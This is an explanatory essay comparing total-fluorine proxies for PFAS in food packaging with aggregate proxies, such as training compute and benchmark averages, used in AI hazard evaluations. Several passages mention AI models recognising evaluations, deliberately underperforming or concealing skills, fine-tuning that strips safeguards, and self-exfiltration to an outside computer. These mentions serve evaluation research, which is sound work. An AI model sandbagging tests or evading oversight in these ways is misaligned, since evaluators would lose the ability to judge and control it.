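# Aggregate proxies and component-level audits in testing AI systems for hazardous content

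## Two ways to test for hazardous content

A test for a hazard can use an overall measure or check for each hazardous component separately. For example, a paper food wrapper may contain PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a class of more than 10,000 persistent fluorinated chemicals, some of which manufacturers have used to stop grease soaking through paper. A laboratory can burn a sample and measure the total fluorine released, which doesn't identify the individual chemicals. Or it can compare the sample with reference standards for particular PFAS, which measures only the substances on its list. Similarly, an evaluator of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can use an overall measure, such as the amount of computation used in training or the model's average score on a set of questions, or test each dangerous skill separately.

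Total fluorine and the average score are aggregate proxies. An aggregate proxy is a single indirect measure of a whole that testers use instead of identifying its parts. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model, is also an aggregate proxy. In a component-level audit, testers look for each hazardous part separately, whether it is a substance, a document, a topic, a skill or an output. Chemists call their version targeted analysis.

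Hazardous content is material that could help cause serious harm. It can be in an AI system's training data, in the model's knowledge and skills, or in its outputs. To test the training data, a developer could use a crude proxy, such as the share of text that comes from technical journals in a sensitive field, or could run a classifier on every document. For knowledge and skills, the usual proxies are training compute and average scores on question sets such as WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A component-level audit instead tests each dangerous skill separately and gives a result for each.

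For outputs, *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents (AI systems that write and run code for a user), derives an aggregate proxy from component-level results. The benchmark has 212 risk tasks, each with a harmless twin. In one risk task, for example, a failing check blocks a code merge, while in its twin the checks pass. The benchmark keeps four runs of each task and four of each twin. Its attack success rate measures how often risk runs end in compromise, counting only tasks whose twin the agent completed all four times. This prevents an agent from looking safe merely because it could not do the job. Every task has its own verdicts, but the rate alone does not show whether failures are spread across the tasks or concentrated in one kind of attack. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, works at the level of individual items.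 One of its experiments gave five language models 200 sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins and half benign controls, and counted how many stand-ins each model flagged and how many controls it flagged by mistake.

### Screening and clearing

How much each kind of mistake matters depends on whether a test is used to screen, which means deciding what deserves a closer look, or to clear, which means deciding that no further look is needed. *Testing for PFAS in food packaging*, from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, recommends total fluorine as a screen. It says companies should measure total fluorine in their paper food packaging and investigate anything above 100 parts per million by talking to the supplier and possibly testing more thoroughly. A company that shipped everything below 100 parts per million without further thought would be using the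 same measurement to clear.

Either use can go wrong in two ways.

| | Test flags the item | Test passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | Correct flag | False clearance |
| **Hazard absent** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Talc, a common filler in plastics, causes false alarms when total fluorine is used to test for PFAS. Curtzwiler, Applegate and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Talc in Polypropylene on Total Fluorine Measurements*, mixed talc into new polypropylene at eight concentrations from zero to 20% by weight. The fluorine reading rose with the amount of talc because talc itself contains fluorine. Enough talc could put packaging over a regulatory limit even without any PFAS.

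False clearances arise at low concentrations. *Development of a Risk Matrix for Assessing PFAS in Food Packaging* (Wack, Apprich and colleagues, 2026) explains that some small-molecule PFAS occur at concentrations well below what a bulk fluorine measurement can detect. According to the testing company Normec Foodcare, the European Union's limits for food packaging are 25 parts per billion for a single PFAS and 50 parts per million, two thousand times as much, for PFAS as a whole. A wrapper could contain one PFAS at ten times its limit and add less than 0.25 parts per million to the total.

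A test can be good enough for screening but unfit for clearing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wrappers contain a hazard, and that a cheap test flags 90 of those 100 along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. If the test is used as a screen, the laboratory analyses only the 180 flagged wrappers, finds 90 of the 100 hazards, and corrects the false alarms. If the test is used to clear wrappers, the other 820 pass without further analysis, including 10 that contain the hazard. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one of them can do. Ten misses may be tolerable for greaseproof paper, but even one may be too many for a model that gives real help with a weapon.

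Lowering the limit often results in fewer false clearances and more false alarms, but it helps only where the hazard changes the reading. A limit low enough to catch the lone PFAS above would also flag a great deal of talc. Wack and colleagues report that high total fluorine is closely associated with PFAS in paper and board, but that in plastics the reading does not reliably indicate whether individual PFAS are present. Testers therefore have to validate a proxy, that is, check it against the outcome it is meant to stand for, separately for each material.

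An average score has the same weakness when the danger comes from one narrow skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, argues that one narrow skill can be enough to cause harm if the system can act through powerful tools or if an important decision depends on its output. A model with one such skill and mediocre results elsewhere could have an unremarkable average.

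### Why testers use proxies at all

Testing for every part is usually impossible, sometimes because there are too many parts. Kimbrough reports in *Should potentially harmful chemicals be appraised by class* that the first global inventory of chemicals registered for commercial production, in 2020, listed 350,000 chemicals and mixtures. The US Environmental Protection Agency catalogues more than 14,000 PFAS alone, and targeted methods typically cover up to 40 of them, according to *Post-ICP Chemical Ionization MS for Total Extractable Organic Fluorine Quantitation*.

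Often the parts are also unknown. Targeted analysis needs a reference standard for each substance, and *Evaluation and comparison of tools used to quantify aggregate PFAS exposure* (Klein, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry develops replacement PFAS faster than standards become available. The campaign group HEAL (2021) and its partners had a laboratory test 42 pieces of disposable food packaging and tableware for both organic fluorine and 55 specific PFAS. Those 55 accounted for less than 1% of the organic fluorine in the treated samples. *Beyond Known PFAS*, a review of measurements in water, soil and living things, gives unidentified shares of extractable organic fluorine ranging from 9% to 98.5%, and notes that some of the unidentified fluorine comes from fluorinated drugs and pesticides.

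Secrecy is another obstacle. AI developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot read the documents, though they may still be able to estimate the training compute. Testers also have reasons for secrecy. The public release of *BioFirewall* leaves out the test sequences to avoid distributing anything hazardous.

Finally, direct tests can be too expensive or too dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) examines uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with a model than with other tools. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to try to build a weapon, so they use a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. The paper acknowledges that performance on such tasks does not always predict what happens in real decisions. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are, and requiring that a safe task predict results on closely similar tasks before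 anyone applies the findings to less similar ones. It gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient standard. An R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation in the outcome unexplained. That may be enough to choose what to investigate next, but it is a weak basis for ending an investigation.

A component-level audit can also give false clearances, even when its list of components is complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also describes the opposite of the narrow-skill case, in which several moderate abilities support effective action once combined in a suitable workflow. Separate tests could pass every one of those abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Anyone who relies on a component-level audit for clearance therefore needs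 a rule for missing or doubtful results. *V³AST-Bench* treats a run with missing safety evidence or a failed detector as unresolved and gives it no safety credit.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A proxy becomes a rule when someone attaches a limit to it. A class threshold is one limit for every member of a group of chemicals or capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that a limit can apply to for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

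A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, combining its likelihood and severity. American aviation has for decades had a risk threshold under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might require that a system not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

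The quantities that are easiest to measure are the least direct indicators of harm. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but compute is only a rough guide to capability. Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter for further scrutiny and some precautionary measures, but never to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. They recommend capability as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk would be the ideal basis for the decision, but they judge current estimates of it too unreliable for that.

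In the terms used above, they want to use compute to screen models and reject using it to clear them. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If crossing a compute threshold is the only thing that triggers a review, every model below the threshold goes ahead unexamined and has in effect been cleared, even if nobody intended that. Using compute only for screening therefore requires some other way to bring small models under review.

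Risk thresholds can still help set capability thresholds. A company first states how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this approach. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk it later estimates, and a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets it treat cyber and biological hazards consistently. But they also note that AI risk is difficult to estimate at all and that companies have an incentive to produce conveniently low estimates. The second problem seems more serious because it carries over to any capability threshold based on those estimates. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds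 but never determine them. That is sensible, though it leaves open what else should help set the capability thresholds.

### The comparison with chemical regulation

In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen argues for learning from older hazards. Around 1961, DuPont's toxicologists realised that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and researchers outside the company learned of this danger only after the chemicals had spread everywhere. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up in the same way, through small exposures that nobody can trace to an identifiable victim. For example, a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower is far harder to detect than one that rejects them outright.

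Bogen is mainly interested in how regulators learned to work with poor measurements. By the early 1980s, American agencies were deriving very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. A 1983 report from the National Research Council, known as the Red Book, responded by separating risk assessment (what the harm is, and how sure anyone can be) from risk management (what to do about it). Bogen wants the same separation for AI, where a developer's choice of evaluation method can settle in advance whether a model looks fit for release. The separation applies directly to proxies. Measuring how much fluorine a wrapper contains is part of risk assessment, but deciding whether a reading below the limit should end the inquiry is part of risk management, because it depends on which errors people are willing to accept.

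Bogen also says the comparison fails in some ways, because the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while new AI models keep appearing and minor tweaks can meaningfully change a model's safety. Unlike limits on industrial chemicals, limits on systems that produce text and images also affect free expression.

The contrast in numbers is weaker than she suggests. Klein and colleagues note that there may be more than 7 million distinct PFAS by one international definition, and chemical regulators have never been able to work through their list either. The point about tweaks is stronger. A PFAS molecule has the same structure in every wrapper, so what toxicologists learn about it in one wrapper applies to the others. But anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can train the model a little further on new material,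 which may remove its safeguards while adding almost nothing to its training compute. The proxy then barely changes, and a validation of the original model does not cover the altered one.

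## When a total can stand in for its parts

A total can sometimes show that every part of a mixture is within a limit, even if no one has identified the parts. If a litre of water contains a total of 8 micrograms of metals, it cannot contain more than 8 micrograms of any one metal, so it meets a limit of 10 micrograms for each. In general, if the amounts c₁, c₂, … cₙ are all zero or more and add up to T, none of them exceeds T. If T is below the limit L, every amount is also below L.

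The argument works in only one direction, because a high total doesn't show that any part exceeds its limit. A total of 40 micrograms might come from one metal at four times its limit or from eight metals at half of theirs. The measurement must also cover every part and be sensitive enough to detect a total as low as the limit for one part. Bulk fluorine tests often aren't sensitive enough to do this for a single PFAS. The amounts also must not be able to cancel each other out. If a developer tests ten skills before and after retraining a model, an average change of zero could mean that nothing changed, or that one dangerous skill improved by 45 points while the other nine fell by 5 each.

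Testers often have an average instead of a total, and an average gives a looser bound. If n equal portions have a mean of m, together they hold n times m, and one portion may hold all of it. The mean therefore shows that every portion is below the limit L only if the mean is below L/n. For example, a laboratory might mix five equal water samples and find 3 micrograms per litre of a metal whose limit is 10. One sample could still contain 15 and the others none, so the laboratory can clear all five only if the mixture reads below 2.

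*The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) stated this rule for batches of a chemical, and American drinking-water law applies it. The *Code of Federal Regulations* lets states allow laboratories to combine up to five samples if the method can detect less than one-fifth of the legal limit. If any inorganic chemical in the mixture reaches one-fifth of its limit, the water system must take follow-up samples within 14 days.

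The rule causes false alarms. Five samples at 3 micrograms each are well within the limit of 10, but their mixture also measures 3, which triggers a retest of every sample. Dorfman pointed out that pooling saves work only if the limit is well above the usual level of impurity. A laboratory can raise the trigger and accept some risk of missing a bad batch, but that risk depends on how the impurity varies between batches, and he knew of no simple general solution. A laboratory that knows the background level can safely use a higher trigger. If every sample contains at least 1 microgram, any four contain at least 4 in total, so a mean below 2.8 is enough to clear all five.

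The same arithmetic applies to test scores. A model that answers 10% of open-ended questions correctly across ten equally large topics may have answered every question in one topic correctly and none in the others. Guessing complicates the calculation for multiple-choice questions, but a model can still score near chance overall while doing well on one topic.

### Unequal potency

So far a unit of one part has counted the same as a unit of any other. Often one part does far more harm per unit than another. If wᵢ is the potency of part i, meaning the harm it causes per unit, and the harms simply add, then the total harm is

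H = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

Replacing every potency with the smallest one gives a lower bound, and replacing every potency with the largest gives an upper bound:

w_min × T ≤ H ≤ w_max × T.

How much a tester can learn from T depends on how far apart the two potencies are. Suppose the highest acceptable harm is 200. If potencies run from 1 to 2, the harm is acceptable for any total below 100 and too high for any total above 200, so only totals between 100 and 200 need a closer look. If potencies run from 1 to 1,000, a total above 200 still means the harm is too high, but only a total below 0.2 means it is acceptable. Totals between 0.2 and 200, a thousandfold range, don't settle the question.

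When some of the parts are harmless, the smallest potency is zero, so no total, however large, proves a hazard. This is why talc can push a wrapper over a fluorine limit. Testers could avoid the problem by weighting each amount by its potency before adding, but they would then have to measure each part separately, which is a component-level audit. A compromise is to divide the class by potency. If testers can measure separate totals for parts with potencies of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, each total determines its group's harm to within a factor of ten.

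Documents in training data probably vary widely in how hazardous they are, but a count of technical documents in a sensitive field gives each one the same weight. If 10,000 of them repeat textbook material and one supplies a step that people could not otherwise find, removing 99% of the documents at random would cut the count a hundredfold and still leave a 1% chance that the important one remains. Removing 99% by a rule that spared that document would not reduce the danger. Two documents may also be harmful only in combination, which a sum over individual documents does not capture.

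### Pooled testing and dilution

A total can also save work when the aim is to find the hazardous items, not just to clear the whole. Dorfman wrote about an American wartime programme that tested every draftee's blood for syphilis. He proposed mixing several men's samples and testing the mixture. The laboratory would then test each man in the group separately only if the mixture was positive.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let k be the number of people in a pool and p the share of people who are infected. One test per pool comes to 1/k tests per person. The pool is negative only if everyone in it is uninfected, which has a probability of (1 − p)ᵏ if infections are independent of one another. Otherwise each person needs one more test. The expected number of tests per person is therefore

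1/k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1% and pools of ten, this is 0.1 + 0.096, or about one test for every five people. The saving shrinks quickly as infection becomes more common. The table lists Dorfman's best pool size for several infection rates, along with how many tests pools of ten would need at each rate.

| Share infected | Best pool size | Tests per 100 people at that size | Tests per 100 people in pools of ten |
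|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 5 | 43 | 50 |
| 10% | 4 | 59 | 75 |
| 20% | 3 | 82 | 99 |
| 30% | 3 | 99 | 107 |

When 30% of people are infected, about 97 in every 100 pools of ten contain at least one infected person, so the laboratory tests the pools and then has to test nearly everyone individually. A developer who screened training documents in batches would likewise have to check nearly every document if almost every batch contained something that needed review.

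Dorfman's formula assumes that one infected sample is enough to make the whole pool test positive. He thought this reasonable for syphilis, because the tests responded even to very dilute samples. Laboratories that pooled samples for COVID-19 had to check whether it held for their tests. Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, mixed one positive sample with different numbers of negative ones, making between 37 and 47 pools of each size. The test detected 97.9% of the positives in pools of eight but only 81.6% in pools of 32. All the positives it missed were samples that contained little virus, for which detection fell from 92.3% in pools of eight to 30% in pools of 32.

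The effect of dilution also depends on how the laboratory makes the pool. In *Pooled sputum to optimise the efficiency and utility*, researchers dipped one swab into ten sputum samples in turn. The smallest amount of virus they could detect rose from 250 to 1,000 copies per swab, a fourfold loss of sensitivity rather than the tenfold loss that simple dilution would predict.

Pooling can work better than the formula predicts when positives come in clusters. Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling of 133,816 SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR tests*, describe five months at a hospital in Jerusalem where pooling saved 76% of the test reactions. The laboratory pooled samples in the order they arrived, so family members and roommates often shared a pool. Infections therefore fell into fewer pools than chance would predict, and each reaction in the pools of eight covered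 4.6 samples instead of the predicted 4.0. Clustering also improved detection, because a strong positive led the laboratory to retest everyone in its pool, including people whose infections were too weak for the pooled test to detect on their own.

A weak positive on its own gets no such help. To check for missed infections, Barak and colleagues retested 1,109 samples from negative pools and found one positive. That means 99.9% of the cleared samples were truly negative, but infections were rare to begin with. At the same rate, the negative pools of eight would have contained about 96 missed infections, compared with 1,993 found in pools of that size. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single positive, but it suggests that the share of infections missed was closer to one in twenty than one in a thousand. Barak and colleagues considered the loss acceptable because people with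 so little virus seem less likely to infect others. That reasoning would not apply to a hazard where the rare, faint case is the one that matters.

### Skills do not add like masses

If a model completes each step of a five-step hazardous task in 80% of attempts, and success at one step is independent of success at the others, it completes all five in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of attempts. A model that always completes four of the steps but never the fifth also averages 80% per step, but it never completes the task.

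The range is wider still if the steps are not independent. If the same attempts succeed at every step, the first model completes the whole task 80% of the time. If every attempt fails at exactly one step, and the failures are spread evenly over the five, the model still scores 80% on each step but never completes the task. An average of 80% is compatible with any success rate from zero to 80%. The rate cannot exceed the average because a model cannot complete the task more often than it completes its weakest step, and that step's success rate is at most the average.

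For a hazard that requires every step, an average score below the limit does clear the model, as long as the steps really are indispensable and the scores reflect how people would use the model. Both conditions can easily fail. If a user can recognise a failed step and try it up to three times, an 80% chance of completing each step becomes 99.2%, and the chance of completing all five rises from 33% to 96%. A user may also be able to do one of the steps without the model, so which model is more dangerous depends on the user. Someone who can do the fifth step will always succeed with the model that fails only that step, but will succeed only 41% of the time with the model that scores 80% on every step.

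Other hazards require only one success. Suppose an attacker can get into a computer network through any of five weaknesses, and a model exploits each in 20% of attempts. If the model tries each weakness once and the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 67% of the time. If the model instead exploits one weakness every time and the other four never, the average is still 20%, but the attacker always gets in.

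The L/n rule applies here too. The chance that at least one route works is never more than the sum of the individual routes' chances, whether or not the routes are independent. An evaluator who knows only the average chance over five routes can be sure that the attacker's chance of success is below 10% only if that average is below 2%.

Many real tasks combine the two patterns, with several possible routes that each take several steps. If there are three independent routes of five steps, and the model completes each step 80% of the time, it has about a 70% chance of completing at least one route. With a single route, the average step score would still be 80%, but the chance would be 33%. An evaluator therefore needs a map of the routes to interpret an average score. The evaluator also needs the map to interpret separate scores for every step, since those scores do not show which steps a person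 could skip.

### Surrogates that improve while the outcome gets worse

The bounds above follow from arithmetic, so they hold whenever their conditions are met. Many proxies have no such guarantee. Training compute, for instance, tends to rise with dangerous skills but is not a sum of them. Using it as a proxy therefore requires evidence that the two rise together, and medical researchers have found that this kind of evidence can be misleading.

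In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. For example, they might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He thought a strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome was not enough.

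He turned this into two conditions. The surrogate must help predict the outcome. And once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. In symbols,

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. The equation fails if a treatment affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects is one of Prentice's examples. He also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to serve for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

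A surrogate that meets the second condition is hard to define. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths when comparing screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but strict enough that women who meet it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

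In the same year, results from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The investigators recruited 2,309 patients, gave them one of three drugs, and randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drug suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients taking the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

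The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though every patient in the comparison had passed the test on the surrogate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses a case like this to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's conditions conceptually important but of limited practical use. Meeting them also does not prove that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind the conditions leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

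Common causes are a particular concern with AI benchmarks. Larger models tend to do better at both exam questions and dangerous tasks, so exam scores may predict dangerous skill quite well across models of different sizes. But if a developer trains a model to fail the exam, its score falls while its dangerous skill may not. In Prentice's terms, this training is a new treatment, and comparisons between models of different sizes do not show that the exam is a valid proxy for the training's effect on dangerous skill.

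### Success at the proxy must be necessary

The CONSORT-Surrogate guidance describes a later approach that requires "causal necessity", meaning that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set a similar condition for AI. They argue that failure at a safe substitute task (the proxy) is a reason to call a model harmless only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The argument that the model is harmless fails if there is even one unanticipated way to do the dangerous task without the proxy skill.

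Passing a proxy test can correlate strongly with success at a dangerous task without being necessary for it. Suppose that 90 of 100 models fail both the proxy and the dangerous task, eight succeed at both, and two fail the proxy but can do the dangerous task. The correlation is almost 0.9, but an evaluator who cleared every model that failed the proxy would release two dangerous ones. Necessity alone doesn't make a proxy useful either. The ability to read instructions may be necessary for many dangerous tasks, but nearly every current language model has it, so testing for it would flag nearly all of them. A good proxy has to be necessary for the dangerous task and hard enough that harmless models fail it.

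Necessity would be very difficult to establish by counting cases. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of models that fail a proxy can do the dangerous task, evaluators would need about 300 independent models that failed the proxy and then all failed the real task. There are not that many independent frontier models, and nobody should run the real task. Evaluators instead have to show, from an understanding of the task, that every feasible route requires the skill being tested.

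For misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to show that every route to harm requires the tested skill. Evaluators would have to understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do, which is demanding but at least a human standard. When the concern is an AI system acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption, because the system might find a route that no human would think of and that does not require the skill.

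A laboratory's reading of a chemical can be wrong in either direction, but a model's test score is mainly a lower bound on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this its central argument. On one computer-security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A model may also learn a missing skill from material supplied while it is being used. The bounds for multi-step tasks therefore need the model's true ceiling on each step, which a test score of zero does not establish.

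Misuse is easier to handle here too, since evaluators only have to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They can give themselves an advantage by testing versions without safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. With an autonomous system, evaluators would have to find everything the system could do, and it might deliberately underperform. Further training can sometimes bring out a skill that a model is concealing, but it requires examples, and people have none for methods of attack that no human has discovered.

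The two cases are less distinct than this suggests. A malicious user could get an unfamiliar route from the model, so evaluators' knowledge of human attackers may be a poor guide even to misuse. But some requirements hold for any agent, however inventive. A system that copies itself to an outside computer, for example, has to move a large file across some connection and find somewhere to run it. Evaluators could reasonably argue that steps like these are necessary, though they would still have to show that the system was not holding back during testing.

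## How chemical class thresholds are set and checked

Chemical regulators apply class thresholds to real products, so we can trace a threshold from the measurement to the limit and see where it goes wrong. Regulators who limit total fluorine treat every PFAS as suspect, including the thousands that nobody has tested. By contrast, food and drug regulators use the threshold of toxicological concern to accept traces of untested substances if people's intake is low enough.

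### What a fluorine reading measures

Laboratories usually measure total fluorine by combustion ion chromatography. A technician grinds up the packaging and heats about 10 milligrams of it to around 1,100 °C in a stream of oxygen, argon and water vapour. This breaks even the strong bond between carbon and fluorine. The fluorine comes off as a gas, which dissolves in water as fluoride ions. An ion chromatograph separates the fluoride from other ions, and the technician compares its signal with those of solutions of known concentration to calculate the mass of fluorine per mass of packaging. Because combustion destroys the original molecules, a mineral filler and a grease-proof coating can give the same reading.

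Total fluorine is the sum of organic fluorine, which is bonded to carbon, as in PFAS, and inorganic fluorine, such as the fluoride in toothpaste. Extractable organic fluorine is the part of the organic fluorine that a solvent such as methanol draws out of a sample. Measuring only the extract avoids most of the inorganic fluorine, but it can miss polymers such as PTFE (Teflon), which may not dissolve.

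Measuring all the organic fluorine in a solid is harder. The usual method is to measure total fluorine, measure the inorganic fluoride separately, and subtract. In *PFAS or Not?*, Sobelman, Rendall-Jackson and Robrock point out that combustion releases fluorine from the whole sample, while the water or buffer solution used to extract the inorganic fluoride may reach only the surface. Suppose a wrapper contains 80 parts per million (ppm) of inorganic fluoride and no PFAS, and the solution extracts only 30 ppm. The subtraction then gives 50 ppm of organic fluorine that doesn't exist. This error follows from how the test works, though the writers have an interest in finding fault with it. Two are lawyers whose firm advises companies on environmental claims, and the third is an engineering consultant.

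### The limits, and why they are not safe doses

*Regulation (EU) 2025/40 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) has applied three PFAS limits to food packaging since 12 August 2026. California and Washington State have their own rules, which cover different ranges of products.

| Rule | Limit | What the laboratory measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU, any one PFAS | 25 parts per billion (ppb) | Named PFAS, leaving out polymers |
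| EU, sum of PFAS | 250 ppb | Named PFAS added together, leaving out polymers |
| EU, all PFAS | 50 ppm | PFAS including polymers, with total fluorine as the usual first measurement |
| California | 100 ppm | Total organic fluorine |
| Washington | 50 ppm | Total fluorine |

When testing against the EU's 250 ppb limit, the laboratory may first break down precursors, larger molecules that can turn into the PFAS on its list.

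The ppm limits make most sense as signs of deliberate use. A company that wants paper to resist grease has to add enough PFAS for the treatment to work, which normally leaves far more fluorine than accidental contamination does. Washington's rule makes this inference explicit by presuming that a manufacturer added PFAS on purpose if total fluorine exceeds 50 ppm, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption with credible evidence that the fluorine came from something else. California's textile law covers PFAS that a manufacturer added for a purpose, and also any PFAS that bring organic fluorine to 100 ppm, or to 50 ppm starting in January 2027.

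A fluorine reading can't confirm the inference because it doesn't show how the fluorine got there. Sobelman and colleagues list process water, recycled material and machine lubricants as accidental sources. Safety data sheets are not much of a substitute, because the American standard requires suppliers to list only hazardous chemicals that make up more than 1% of a product. That is 10,000 ppm, so a product could exceed California's limit many times over without any PFAS appearing on the sheet.

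None of these figures is a dose that toxicologists consider safe. The preamble to the EU regulation describes the hazards of PFAS as having a "non-threshold nature", meaning that no exposure is low enough to rule out harm, and calls exposure from food packaging an unacceptable risk. The Food Packaging Forum's *PPWR PFAS limits apply from August 12* (2026) says that the EU limits cover PFAS present by accident as well as PFAS added deliberately, and that they apply to the amount in the packaging, not the amount that passes into food.

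Whether a limit of 25 ppb of PFOA in food wrappers is safe depends on how much of the PFOA passes into food, which the limit does not cover. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a tolerable weekly intake of 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for four PFAS combined, including PFOA. For a 60-kilogram person, that is about 38 nanograms a day. Under European food law, a kilogram of food is conventionally assumed to touch six square decimetres of packaging. At 50 grams per square metre, that much paper weighs 3 grams and, at the limit, contains 75 nanograms of PFOA. If all of it passed into a kilogram of food that someone ate every day, that person would take in twice the tolerable amount. In experiments with PFOA's chemical family, however, between 0.2% and 11% passed into food, which would give at most about 8 nanograms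 a day.

### How total fluorine misses a single PFAS

Fluorine makes up about 69% of the mass of PFOA (C₈HF₁₅O₂), because its fifteen fluorine atoms account for 285 of its molecular mass of 414. In a wrapper, 1 ppm of PFOA therefore adds 0.69 ppm of fluorine, about one-seventieth of the 50 ppm limit. But 1 ppm is 1,000 ppb, which is 40 times the 25 ppb limit for any one PFAS. PFOA alone would reach the fluorine limit only at about 73 ppm, which is 2,900 times the limit for a single PFAS.

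Lowering the fluorine limit would not help, because PFOA at 25 ppb adds only 0.017 ppm of fluorine, and untreated paper can easily contain several hundred times that much from other sources.

Even so, the EU lets inspectors use total fluorine to clear packaging samples. The European Commission's *Guidance document for Regulation (EU) 2025/40 on packaging and packaging waste* (2026) recommends a stepwise test and says that a sample below 50 ppm of total fluorine "could be considered compliant". It adds that, on the evidence the Commission has, every sample that passes the fluorine test also meets the two ppb limits. It mentions a meta-analysis of earlier tests but gives no reference or figures for it.

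The Commission's claim is about packaging that laboratories have tested, so the PFOA calculation, which shows only what is possible, does not refute it. The claim may well be true if manufacturers either treat paper heavily with PFAS or don't treat it at all. It would become less reliable if a company found a treatment that worked at very low concentrations, or if a contaminated supply added a few hundred ppb. Australia's National Measurement Institute made a cardboard sample roughly like this to test laboratories. It contained about 460 ppb of named PFAS, three of them well above 25 ppb each, so it would have broken both ppb limits, but those PFAS contributed only about 0.3 ppm of fluorine.

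Inspectors could check the Commission's claim fairly easily by running targeted analysis on packaging that had passed the fluorine test. By the calculation given earlier for AI models, finding no breach in about 300 independent samples would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such packages exceed the ppb limits, at least for the PFAS on the laboratory's list.

There is also some doubt about what the 50 ppm limit refers to. The regulation sets it for PFAS, but the Commission's draft slides on testing, *PFAS in food-contact packaging*, describe it as a limit on total fluorine. The two limits differ because fluorine is only part of the mass of a PFAS. A wrapper with 60 ppm of PFOA would exceed a 50 ppm limit on PFAS, but that PFOA would contribute only about 41 ppm of fluorine. The discrepancy is small compared with the 2,900-fold gap above, but it also makes false clearances more likely.

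### Fluorine that is not PFAS

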